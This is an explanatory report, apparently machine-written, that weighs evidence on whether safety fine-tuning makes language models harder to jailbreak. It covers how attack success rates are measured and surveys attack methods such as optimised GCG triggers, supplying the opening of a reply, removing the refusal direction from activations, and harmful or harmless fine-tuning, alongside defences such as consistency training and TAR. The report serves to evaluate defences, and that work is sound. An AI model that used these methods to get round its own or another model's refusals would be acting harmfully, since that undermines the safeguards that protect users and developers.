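# Does safety fine-tuning reliably make language models harder to jailbreak? The evidence and the counter-examples

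## What safety fine-tuning is and how jailbreak resistance is measured

Safety fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model, meant to make it refuse or otherwise avoid harmful output. Companies that make chat assistants rely on it because a model trained only to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too. A jailbreak is an input, or a manipulation of the model itself, that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. People in the field often assume that safety fine-tuning makes a model harder to jailbreak, since it strengthens the refusals that jailbreaks defeat. That assumption could mean at least three different things, and the number researchers use to test it depends on several choices unrelated to the model.

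### How a chat model comes to refuse

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a chat model into three stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and acquires most of its abilities. Instruction fine-tuning then gets it to respond to requests, and safety fine-tuning comes last.

The simplest form of safety fine-tuning is supervised. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the model's weights (the numbers set by training) to make those refusals more probable. The training minimises the average of ℓ(f(x), y), where x is the request, f the model, y the preferred reply and ℓ a loss that grows as the model assigns that reply less probability. Preference training adds a second, worse reply to each request. Direct preference optimisation, a common variant, makes the preferred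 reply more probable and the worse one less probable, relative to the instruction-tuned model it started from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same aim but uses a separate model to score replies.

These methods all work on what the model writes, while others work on its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between request and reply. Developers may train the model to produce different activations than it normally would on harmful material, or disturb the activations during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. They hope that a harmful reply depends on similar activations however the attacker words the request, so that this training also protects against attacks missing from the training data.

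Jain and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language in which certain combinations of task and object counted as unsafe, then checked the results on Meta's Llama models. Safety fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, and the change acted mainly on inputs that the model already separated out as unsafe. Jailbreak inputs produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so the change had little effect on them. This would explain why safety fine-tuning can make a model better at refusing plain requests but add little resistance to jailbreaks, though it gives no particular reason to expect resistance to fall.

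### Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data

Businesses also fine-tune models on harmless data for their own purposes, and this tends to weaken the models' refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early report of this effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reported it after training on school mathematics problems, though refusals weakened less than after training on harmful data.

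*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied safety fine-tuning and then ordinary fine-tuning, so the two effects are easy to tell apart. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of direct requests (harmful requests with no attack applied). Refusal training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples reduced that to 0%. Training on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 85.7% for the 256-example version and 59.6% for the other. With LoRA, a technique that needs less compute and restricts how far training can change the model, it rose only to 24.5% and 11.0%.

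After the 100-example training, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0%. Guo and colleagues infer that the model had kept its internal representation of harm but lost the link between that representation and refusal. As evidence, they report that copying the refusal-trained model's final-layer activations into the damaged model restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusal words outscored compliance words.

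The refusal training in this experiment worked as intended, and the harmless training undid it. Results like this are therefore not counter-examples to the claim that safety fine-tuning makes models harder to jailbreak, because they concern the effect of a different kind of training.

### Three versions of the claim

A model's jailbreak resistance is how rarely it produces harmful output under a specified set of attacks, by an attacker with specified access to the model. It is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that yield output judged harmful. A lower ASR means the model is more resistant.

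- The average claim: over a stated set of attacks, safety fine-tuning lowers the mean ASR. One attack that works better than before does not refute this. A mean that fails to fall would, provided the set of attacks is broad enough that nobody could have picked it for the result.
- The every-attack claim: safety fine-tuning lowers the ASR of each attack. A single attack whose ASR stays level or rises refutes it.
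- The no-loss claim: under no attack does resistance fall below that of the starting model. A single attack refutes this too, but only if its ASR rises, and only if the researchers ran it on the starting model under the same conditions.

Suppose three attacks succeed 40%, 30% and 5% of the time before training, and 10%, 10% and 15% afterwards. The mean drops from 25% to about 12%, so the claim about the average is true. The other two claims are false, because the third attack now works three times as often. A developer who reports only the mean would be accurate but would omit this increase, which is what an attacker most wants to know.

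### Attack success rate and the choices behind it

The ASR is the share of test requests that produce at least one harmful output within the allowed attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability and ask when two such estimates can be validly compared. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be invalid at any sample size. Whether two ASRs are comparable depends on the requests, the attack, the judge and the number of attempts.

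Test sets sometimes include harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues went through 160 prompts from an earlier benchmark and found some that asked for tips on adult dating apps. They judged that, of the ten prompts on political activities, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. On such a set, a model that learns to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) will appear more resistant to jailbreaks.

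An attack's settings can determine how successful it appears. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% of requests, while one that sets the request in layered fiction succeeded on 32%. When they limited the rewording attack to a single search and allowed the fictional one five replies, the rewording attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fictional one's rose to 66%. Results also depend on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. A fixed list of old jailbreak prompts can only test whether a new model resists those prompts.

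The judge is the classifier, model or person that decides whether an output counts as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Pooled across three models, the attack success rate (ASR) was 96.0% with a keyword judge, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It was 62.7% with a fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% with a language model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers also read 50 of Vicuna's replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

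Even a judge of fixed accuracy can create a difference where none exists. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and FPR for the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The expected ASR is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate (ASR), 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured ASRs are 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second because the judge's error rates differ between the two. The judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. This matters for comparisons before and after safety fine-tuning, which changes how a model phrases its replies and so may also change the judge's errors.

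More attempts raise the ASR of any attack whose outcome involves chance. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, that is 1% after one attempt, about 60% after 90 and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one method had 392 responses per request and the other had one.

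Repeating a request can get a model to comply even without a jailbreak prompt. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B. With one reply per request, the language-model judge found no successes. With 100 replies per request, it found at least one success for half the requests, while a rough manual check put the figure at about 42%. They tested small models, did not repeat the whole experiment and claim no statistical significance, but success rose with the number of replies, as the formula predicts.

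### What the attacker can reach

A resistance figure also means little without the attacker's level of access. At the lowest level, the attacker can only write prompts and read the model's replies. Some programming interfaces also let the user supply the opening words of the reply. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found that the same kind of misleading text raised the average ASR by 2.8 to 5.0 points when placed at the end of the user's prompt, and by 34.6 to 41.4 points when placed at the start of the reply. Among commercial models tested on one set of requests, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's ASR rose from 1.5% to 75.8%, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 0.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse a harmful prompt but seldom teaches them to scrutinise a harmful reply already under way.

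An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware can also read and alter its internal activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. This gave them the refusal direction, which separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. Removing this direction from the activations made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga.

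Later work suggests that a single direction is probably too simple as a theory of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research that found families of directions capable of controlling refusal, and other research that separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so that a jailbroken model may still internally represent a request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A single direction therefore remains useful for manipulating refusal, for attackers as well as researchers. Training that leaves refusal dependent on such a direction could help against jailbreak prompts but do nothing against someone who can alter the model's internals.

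Access to the weights is the highest level of access an attacker can have, because it includes all the levels above and allows permanent changes to the model. Arditi and colleagues built their intervention into the weights of Llama-2 7B. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% on direct requests to 22.6% with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

Someone with the weights can also retrain the model, so at this level the harmless fine-tuning of Guo and colleagues is itself an attack. The fair comparison is between models with and without the earlier refusal training, after all have been fine-tuned on the same 100 harmless examples. Guo and colleagues made this comparison on two model families with two harmless datasets. The version trained on 256 refusal examples ended less safe than the one with no extra refusal training in all four combinations, by roughly 4 to 10 points.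 The version trained on about 10,000 ended safer in three of the four. Taken at face value, the 256-example result would count against the no-loss claim, but two training runs per condition are weak evidence for gaps of that size.

### How large a difference has to be

Any test uses a sample of the harmful requests it might have used, so two ASRs will differ somewhat by luck. For two models tested on n requests each, with success rates p1 and p2, the standard error of the difference is

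√( p1(1 − p1)/n + p2(1 − p2)/n ).

In a hypothetical test of 200 requests, an attack succeeds on 60 (30%) before safety fine-tuning and 44 (22%) afterwards. The difference is 8 points, with a standard error of √(0.00105 + 0.00086), or about 4.4 points. The 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.6 to 16.6 points. Because this interval includes zero, the result is compatible with no change, although many would report it as an improvement of a quarter. With 1,000 requests and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 4 to 12 points.

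The formula assumes that the two samples are independent. When both models answer the same requests, as they usually do, a paired test that looks at which requests changed outcome is normally more sensitive. The formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model complies with none of 200 requests, its estimated standard error is zero, as if its resistance were certain. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore recommends the Wilson interval, which extends from 0% to about 1.9% for 0 out of 200. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) combines Wilson intervals with a standard test for the difference between two proportions.

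The standard error also takes both models as given, so it covers the sampling of test requests but not variation between training runs. This limit matters more for the cases in this report. The same recipe gives a different model when the training seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) changes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82 from one recipe in its most extreme case. Adding test requests narrows the interval around a particular pair of models, but it cannot show that the recipe would give a similar result if it were run again.

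### A comparison of 32 models

Li and colleagues' study, published in January 2026, is among the broadest applications of these measures. It covers 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion weights, and uses about 22,000 harmful prompts and 56 jailbreak techniques. A classifier judged each response nine times, and the study used the majority verdict. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was the most resistant model. Size did not predict resistance, and in most families the larger models were more vulnerable.

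The most relevant finding is that post-training and distillation may systematically degrade safety. Post-training is any training after the first large stage, and here it mostly means specialising a model for step-by-step reasoning. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In the most striking case, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after distillation on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, measured on one set of requests with misleading text at the end of the prompt. Other models under the same kind of attack barely changed, and two improved, so "systematically" may overstate the pattern.

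The judge may also have overstated how unsafe reasoning models are. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe, and they acknowledge that their judge sometimes flagged reasoning that discussed a harmful request before refusing it. Qwen3-32B is an Alibaba model that can answer with or without reasoning. On one benchmark, 7.0% of its responses were counted as unsafe without reasoning and 21.9% with it. The second figure falls to 13.3% when only final answers are counted.

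The training behind these results aimed to improve reasoning, so they are evidence of how ordinary fine-tuning can affect a model's existing refusals. Differences between model families can't settle any of the three claims either, because the developers used different data and methods throughout. Testing the claims requires comparing the same model before and after safety fine-tuning, and the study includes no such pair.

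## Training on refusals and on consistent answers: cases where resistance rose

Training a model on refusals makes it refuse more harmful requests, at least when users state them plainly. That doesn't establish that the model is harder to jailbreak, and several of the experiments cited as evidence that it is did not test the starting model under attack. They are still the best evidence available for the claim. In some of them, attackers had to work many times harder after the training, and in others, an attack that had usually worked mostly failed.

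### Refusals mixed into instruction tuning

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2024), Bianchi and colleagues added a few hundred safety examples, each a harmful request paired with a refusal, to an ordinary set of instructions and answers. After training on the mixture, Meta's LLaMA-7B gave fewer harmful answers. The study did not test attacks that use optimisation to search for a weakness in the trained model, so the result is little evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

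*Alignment Under Pressure* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) reports such an attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned with the same recipe and 2,000 safety examples, the amount that had given the safest model in the original work. The attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), requires the model's weights and automatically searches for a short, usually meaningless string (a trigger) that makes the model comply when added after a request. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests. An attacker who also had 89 checkpoints saved during the safety fine-tuning succeeded on 68%, because the checkpoints gave the search a better starting point.

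Yang and colleagues report no jailbreak result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before this extra training, so we can't tell from the 56% whether the training raised or lowered resistance. Meta had already trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and GCG might have succeeded on 30% of them beforehand, or on 90%. The paper's 100% success rate for the untreated model comes from prompt injection, a different attack in which an instruction hidden in a document makes the model print a fixed word, so it can't serve as a baseline.

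The 56% is also best treated as approximate. It comes from a keyword judge, a kind that can greatly overstate success. A second judge scored how fully each reply answered the harmful request, from 0 to 1, and the averages were 0.34 for standard GCG and 0.50 with checkpoints. An earlier version of the paper reported success rates of 20% and 60% for the same two attacks, but it used triggers of three tokens (the word fragments a model reads) instead of five and tested only ten requests. The 95% Wilson interval for two successes in ten runs from about 6% to 51%. Checkpoints helped the attacker in both versions, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

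The prompt-injection experiments in the same paper do include the starting models. The defence was SecAlign, which uses preference training to make a model ignore instructions hidden in its data. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, standard GCG succeeded on 100% of 50 test cases before the training and 6% afterwards. Allowing the search many more steps raised this only to 12%, but access to the checkpoints raised it to 88%. On Mistral-7B, the success rate fell from 100% to 18%, then rose to 96% with access to the checkpoints. SecAlign does not teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so these results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. They do show that a gain measured against one attack can mostly disappear against a better-informed version of it.

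### The purple problem

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) counted an output as unsafe if it contained the word "purple" and as safe otherwise. This definition is unambiguous and needs no judge to apply it, so any failure must come from the training rather than a vague definition of harm.

Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate 3,552 questions likely to prompt answers containing the word, on topics from science to fairy tales, and set aside 285 for testing. They started with an instruction-tuned LLaMA, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat, each with about 7 billion weights. They trained these models with direct preference optimisation, using answers without the word as the preferred ones, and then used GCG to find triggers for the trained models.

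Kim and colleagues next tried adversarial training, which adds known attacks to the training data. They attached ten working triggers to half the training questions and trained the models further. They tested the retrained models first on ten new triggers made for the earlier models, and then on triggers re-optimised for the retrained models. The table gives the share of test outputs that contained the forbidden word.

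| Test | Instruction-tuned LLaMA | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, plain questions | 88.4% | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| After preference training, plain questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After preference training, with triggers | 98.9% | 96.5% | 100% |
| After adversarial training, triggers made for the earlier model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After adversarial training, triggers made for the new model | 91.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

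The training worked perfectly on plain questions, and adversarial training stopped every new trigger of the type it had covered. But the adaptive attack broke all three models, although it succeeded on Llama-2-chat only after Kim and colleagues changed how they set up the search. Without that attack, the evaluation would have shown complete success.

Both kinds of training made the attack take more effort, though with a large budget it still got the model to produce the word nearly every time. For the instruction-tuned LLaMA, GCG found a working trigger of 20 tokens in 100 steps. After preference training it needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps, and after adversarial training it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. An attacker who gave up after 100 steps would have broken the starting model but neither trained version. Whether resistance rose therefore depends on how much effort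 the stated attack includes.

Needing twenty-three times as many steps is a real obstacle for someone renting a graphics card for an afternoon, but a minor one for a well-funded group, particularly if a single trigger works on many requests, as these did. The longer triggers would also be easier to spot, so the added difficulty might matter more in a product that screens its inputs than in a model people run at home.

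Kim and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning cannot enforce such a simple rule, there is little hope for complicated ones. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a rule that is simple for people to state may be hard for a model to learn. Chat models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones internally, as Arditi and colleagues showed in their work on the refusal direction, and safety fine-tuning can build on that separation. Models may have no comparable distinction for a colour word that appears in harmless text about grapes and hair dye. However, the test was easier to pass in one respect, because Kim and colleagues did not require the trained models to remain useful. They excluded only models that had obviously broken down, for instance by producing gibberish.

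### Preference training and training on example answers

Some kinds of safety training may increase resistance to attack more than others. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy compared models that had preference training with models that had only supervised training on example answers. They used GCG to make three triggers for each model, allowing up to 24 hours per search, and tested the triggers on 25 harmful requests. Llama Guard, a classifier, judged the replies.

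After 100 steps of the search, triggers had raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 40 points or more on the models trained only on examples, but had not raised it at all on two preference-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Even with the full search, triggers made for Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its ASR by an average of only 4 points.

Meade and colleagues measured how much a trigger raised the attack success rate, rather than the rate itself. This keeps an attack from looking effective just because the model already complies with plain requests, meaning those without the trigger. But it also limits the rise that can be measured, since a model that complies with 30% of plain requests can rise by at most 70 points. Two of the models trained on examples, Vicuna-7B and Koala-7B, complied with plain requests more often than the others, so the measure may understate how vulnerable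 they were.

The two groups differ in much more than the training method. Different developers trained them on different data, in different amounts, and people had searched several of the preference-trained models for weaknesses before release. Two further comparisons in the paper help to separate the effects of these differences.

In one comparison the underlying model stayed the same. Meade and colleagues took Llama-2-7B as it was after pre-training, the same model from which Meta built Llama-2-7B-Chat, and made three versions of it by training on examples:

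- One learned from answers that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written.
- One learned from the data of Bianchi and colleagues, with its added refusals.
- One learned from answers that a model had generated under a short list of written guidelines.

All three refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models, but triggers broke their refusals within the first few steps of the search. Model family cannot explain this, because Llama-2-7B-Chat belongs to the same family and resisted. The most informative case is the version that copied Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers, which learned its refusals but almost none of its resistance. The result for the second version also suggests that Bianchi and colleagues' recipe teaches refusal without giving much protection against an optimised attack.

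In the other comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a small model, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, twice on the same human preference data, once with supervised training and once with direct preference optimisation. Triggers broke both copies equally fast and raised the attack success rate by similar amounts. This is the only pair in the study that differs only in training method.

Meade and colleagues suspect that preference training didn't work properly because the model was too small or there was too little data. They may be right, but other results also suggest that preference training isn't the whole explanation. Triggers broke the defenses of the models in the purple problem, which had also had preference training. Meade and colleagues also confirmed an earlier finding that triggers made on open models work against GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. GPT-4 largely resisted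 the same triggers.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was probably hard to break because of something in Meta's whole programme of safety training, such as its scale, its data, the human testing that fed into it, or preference training in combination with these. The study compares finished models with one another, so it can't show which of these mattered or how much any single model gained. For developers, the practical lesson is that a good refusal rate on plain requests, reached with a modest set of examples, is poor evidence of resistance to an optimised attack. The study doesn't support a broader recommendation to use preference training.

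These open preference-trained models also resisted attackers with less access. Someone who can only write prompts cannot run GCG on the target, but can try triggers made on another model. Meade and colleagues tried triggers from 21 sources, and almost none worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β. The triggers worked much more often on several of the models trained on examples, including the one trained with Bianchi and colleagues' data.

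### Consistency training

Refusal training usually shows a model a request and a suitable answer. Consistency training builds on behaviour the model already has. A model often refuses a plain request but complies when someone wraps it in a story or a role, and consistency training aims to make it refuse both versions.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two forms of consistency training on four of Google's open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and made several disguised versions of each. They also used the same methods against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever its user appears to believe.

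The simpler form works on outputs. The starting model answers the plain request, and training then makes that answer more probable when the model sees the disguised version. If x is the plain request, x′ the disguised one and y the starting model's own answer to x, the training minimises

−log π(y | x′),

where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to y. This is ordinary supervised training except for where the answers come from. Answers that people or older models wrote can fall behind a developer's current policy, and can teach a capable model to write like a weaker one. Fresh answers from the model itself avoid both problems.

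The second form works on activations. It trains the model so that its internal activations on the disguised request come close to those of the starting model on the plain request. The quantity it minimises is the average of

‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that both requests share at the end, where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the starting model, which stay fixed. Irpan and colleagues first tried to match activations at every position, but training became unstable. Restricting it to the shared ending solved this at a price, because the method then has less to work with when a jailbreak adds its text after the request.

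A preliminary test gave them reason to expect that matching activations would help. On Gemma 2 2B, they copied the activations from a neutral question into the model while it read a version of the question that suggested a wrong answer. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied activations at only one layer, the rate was 65%, so the training covers all layers.

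Both forms of consistency training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to jailbreaks. The output form reduced jailbreaks more, while the activation form hardly changed how often the model refused harmless requests, so a developer choosing between them has to weigh resistance against over-refusal. For each method, Irpan and colleagues picked the learning rate that best balanced avoiding harmful answers against answering harmless requests, so they would not have picked a version that simply refused everything. Unlike the test of Bianchi and colleagues' recipe on Llama-3, this experiment compares one model before and after training. It supports the claim that safety fine-tuning increases resistance on average, for disguised requests.

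In the sycophancy experiments, Irpan and colleagues also ran direct preference optimisation on the same pairs, with the answer to the plain question as the preferred one. It did extremely well on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but worst of all the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sycophancy is not jailbreaking, but the reversal between the two models is another reason to doubt that preference training is better in general.

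### A small test on Qwen

An informal experiment from 2026 tested an independent reinvention of the activation form of consistency training on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model. It covered one kind of disguise, a fictional pretext, and used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with 50 held out for testing. The model refused about 20% of those 50 requests when disguised before training, and just under 90% afterward. Refusals also rose under a second, similar pretext that was not used in training.

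Fifty requests are few, but the 95% interval calculated from the standard error is roughly 14 points either side, so chance in the choice of requests cannot account for a difference of almost 70 points. Two other features of the experiment probably affect the figure. The experimenter compared several settings on the same 50 requests, which tends to make the best one look better than it is. A keyword judge counted the refusals, so the figures measure how often the model used refusal phrases, not how harmful its other replies were. The model has only 1.5 billion weights, so many of those replies may have been useless to an attacker.

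The experiment also compared the activation method with ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the model to answer the disguised requests with its own refusals. Fine-tuning raised refusals of disguised requests less than the activation method did. It also raised refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from an already high 58% to 72%. The activation method brought no such increase.

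Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own refusals is essentially the output form of consistency training, which beat the activation form against jailbreaks in Irpan and colleagues' tests but came second in the Qwen experiment. The reason could be the difference in model size, or that the Qwen training changed only some of the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage in the Qwen comparison because its training data included only refusals. Developers normally add harmless requests with helpful answers to keep a model from refusing too much. In both experiments, training on disguised requests made the model refuse more of them, but a different form worked better in each.

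Neither form of consistency training can improve on the behaviour it copies. If a model complies with a plain harmful request, the training will teach it to comply with the disguised version too, unless someone filters those cases out, as the Qwen experiment did for its ordinary fine-tuning. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani (2026), which found that the method can make existing misalignment worse. In the Qwen experiment, matching activations alone quickly broke the model, which began to treat every request as the same programming exercise. Adding a second training term that penalised any change in the model's answers to plain requests prevented this. When that term had its smallest weight, the model resisted the unfamiliar pretext best, but it also refused fewer of the plain harmful requests than before.

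## Tamper-resistant training: more compliance with plain harmful requests on one benchmark

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune its refusals away, sometimes using only harmless data. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a form of safety fine-tuning meant to make this harder. In a 2026 experiment, a model trained with TAR complied with about four times as many plain harmful requests from one benchmark as it had before the training. It complied with fewer on another benchmark, and it was much more resistant than the starting model when an attacker removed its refusal direction.

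### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate the attack during training and reward the model for surviving it. The attack is itself a training run, so TAR has one training loop inside another. In the version that protects refusals, each step of the outer loop goes as follows:

1. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the current model on harmful answers for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
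2. At several points along the way, the developers measure how strongly the copy prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, using the loss from direct preference optimisation.
3. They work out what change to the copy's weights would strengthen that preference, then apply the change to the original model. This is an approximation, because tracing the effect of the original weights through all 64 steps would cost too much.
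4. A retain loss protects ordinary ability. On harmless text, it penalises poor predictions and any drift in the model's internal activations away from those of the starting model.

If θ stands for the model's weights, the training minimises

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ),

where attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, E is the average over simulated attacks, L_TR is low when the attacked copy prefers refusals, and the two λs set the balance between the terms.

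The first term depends only on attacked copies of the model and the second only on harmless text, so neither measures how the untampered model answers a harmful request. The model learned to refuse such requests in earlier training, and the outer loop can weaken those refusals without raising the loss.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that this gap matters. The version of TAR that removes dangerous knowledge normally begins by scrambling the model's activations on the relevant texts. Without that step, the trained model answered 47.3% of multiple-choice biosecurity questions correctly before any attack but only 35.5% on average after one (guessing gives 25%), so it was safer after tampering than before. With the step, the figures were 28.1% and 35.2%.

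For the refusal version, the researchers started from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ran 100 outer steps and then added 100 steps of ordinary instruction training to recover some lost ability. They tested it with jailbreak prompts from HarmBench after each of five fine-tuning attacks. The average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the starting model after the same attacks. This is a modest improvement, and most of the paper is about the knowledge version.

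Before any tampering, jailbreak prompts had an ASR of 14.7% on the starting model and 31.4% on TAR, according to a table in the appendix. Tamirisa and colleagues write in the caption that this rate "is not a priority for us". They had excluded jailbreak prompts from the attacks they set out to stop, so they never claimed an improvement here. But people will try jailbreak prompts on any released model, and the training more than doubled their success rate. Tamirisa and colleagues' own measurements therefore make TAR a counter-example to the no-loss claim. Each rate is an average over several jailbreaks, so the increase also counts against the average claim when the stated attacks are only jailbreak prompts.

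### A comparison of TAR and SEAM

Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) asked in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* whether an attacker needs to fine-tune such models at all. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with TAR and another with SEAM, the method that *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduced.

SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Its training pushes the direction in which the weights would move to learn harmful answers until it is nearly opposite to the direction in which they would move to learn harmless ones, so that teaching the model harmful answers also degrades its ordinary ability. Two further loss terms move the model away from harmful answers and train it on refusals, so SEAM, unlike TAR, directly rewards the untampered model for refusing.

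Kuo and colleagues used harmful requests from three public test sets and judged all replies with the same classifier, which has 13 billion weights. The table gives the ASR with no attack, with an attack that supplies the opening words of the reply, and after an attacker with access to the model's weights has removed the refusal direction.

| Test set | Model | No attack | Reply opening supplied | Refusal direction removed |
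|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Starting model | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Starting model | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | Starting model | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM lowered every attack success rate, though sometimes by only a percentage point. TAR lowered all three rates on BeaverTails and gave far more protection than SEAM when the refusal direction was removed. On HarmBench, however, TAR raised the attack success rate from 7% to 29% with no attack, and from 11% to 27% when the attacker supplied the start of the reply.

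Whether TAR makes the model harder to jailbreak on average depends on which attacks are counted. Over the three test sets, TAR raised the mean attack success rate from 8.3% to 12.7% with no attack, but lowered it from 93% to about 40% with the refusal direction removed. A company that offers the model only through a chat window would care about the increase, because its users cannot edit the weights. The drop matters more to a company that publishes the weights, though its users can send plain requests too.

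The TAR model already complied with 29% of plain HarmBench requests, and supplying the opening of the reply did not raise that rate. Meade and colleagues measured triggers by how much they raised compliance over plain requests. By that measure, TAR would look more resistant to this attack than the starting model, even though it would give more than twice as many harmful answers.

### How firm the HarmBench result is

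Kuo and colleagues don't state how many requests they used, so the standard error of the difference has to remain a function of that number, n:

√((0.07 × 0.93 + 0.29 × 0.71)/n) = √(0.271/n).

With 100 requests, the standard error would be 5.2 points, and the 95% interval for the 22-point rise would run from about 12 to 32 points. With 200 requests, the standard error would be 3.7 points, and the interval would run from about 15 to 29. The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of requests if the test set was of reasonable size. The improvement on BeaverTails, from 13% to 5%, is less certain. With 100 requests, its interval would run from just above zero to about 16 points.

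The paper does not explain the rise. Kuo and colleagues describe the rates with no attack as low for all models and benchmarks, and they say in the abstract that the rates for the protected models are below 10%. The 29% rate is inconsistent with both statements.

Their tests on other models don't show whether the rise recurs, because they report those models' no-attack rates only on BeaverTails, where TAR had also helped the 8-billion-weight model. There, TAR lowered the rate from 15% to 4% for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, from 16% to 6% for one with 3 billion, from 30% to 1% for a small Qwen model, and from 6% to 5% for a small Gemma model.

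The appendix gives indirect evidence about HarmBench. The attack on the refusal direction tries up to 96 variants of the same edit on the largest model and counts a request as answered if any variant works. Kuo and colleagues also report the success rate of one variant chosen at random, which should be fairly close to the rate with no attack because a single variant often has little effect. On HarmBench, this rate was 30% for the large TAR model, so the 29% in the main table is unlikely to be a misprint. It was 1% and 2% for the TAR models with 1 and 3 billion weights, so those two models probably refused most plain HarmBench requests, and the rise may not be a general effect of TAR. The comparison is rough because on AdvBench a random variant gave 13% for the large model, compared with 4% with no attack.

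### Two figures for the same attack

In the main table, TAR has an attack success rate of 33% on HarmBench with the refusal direction removed, but elsewhere the paper reports 77% for the full search over variants. The two figures are 62% and 68% on AdvBench, and they match on BeaverTails. For the SEAM model of the same size, they match on all three benchmarks.

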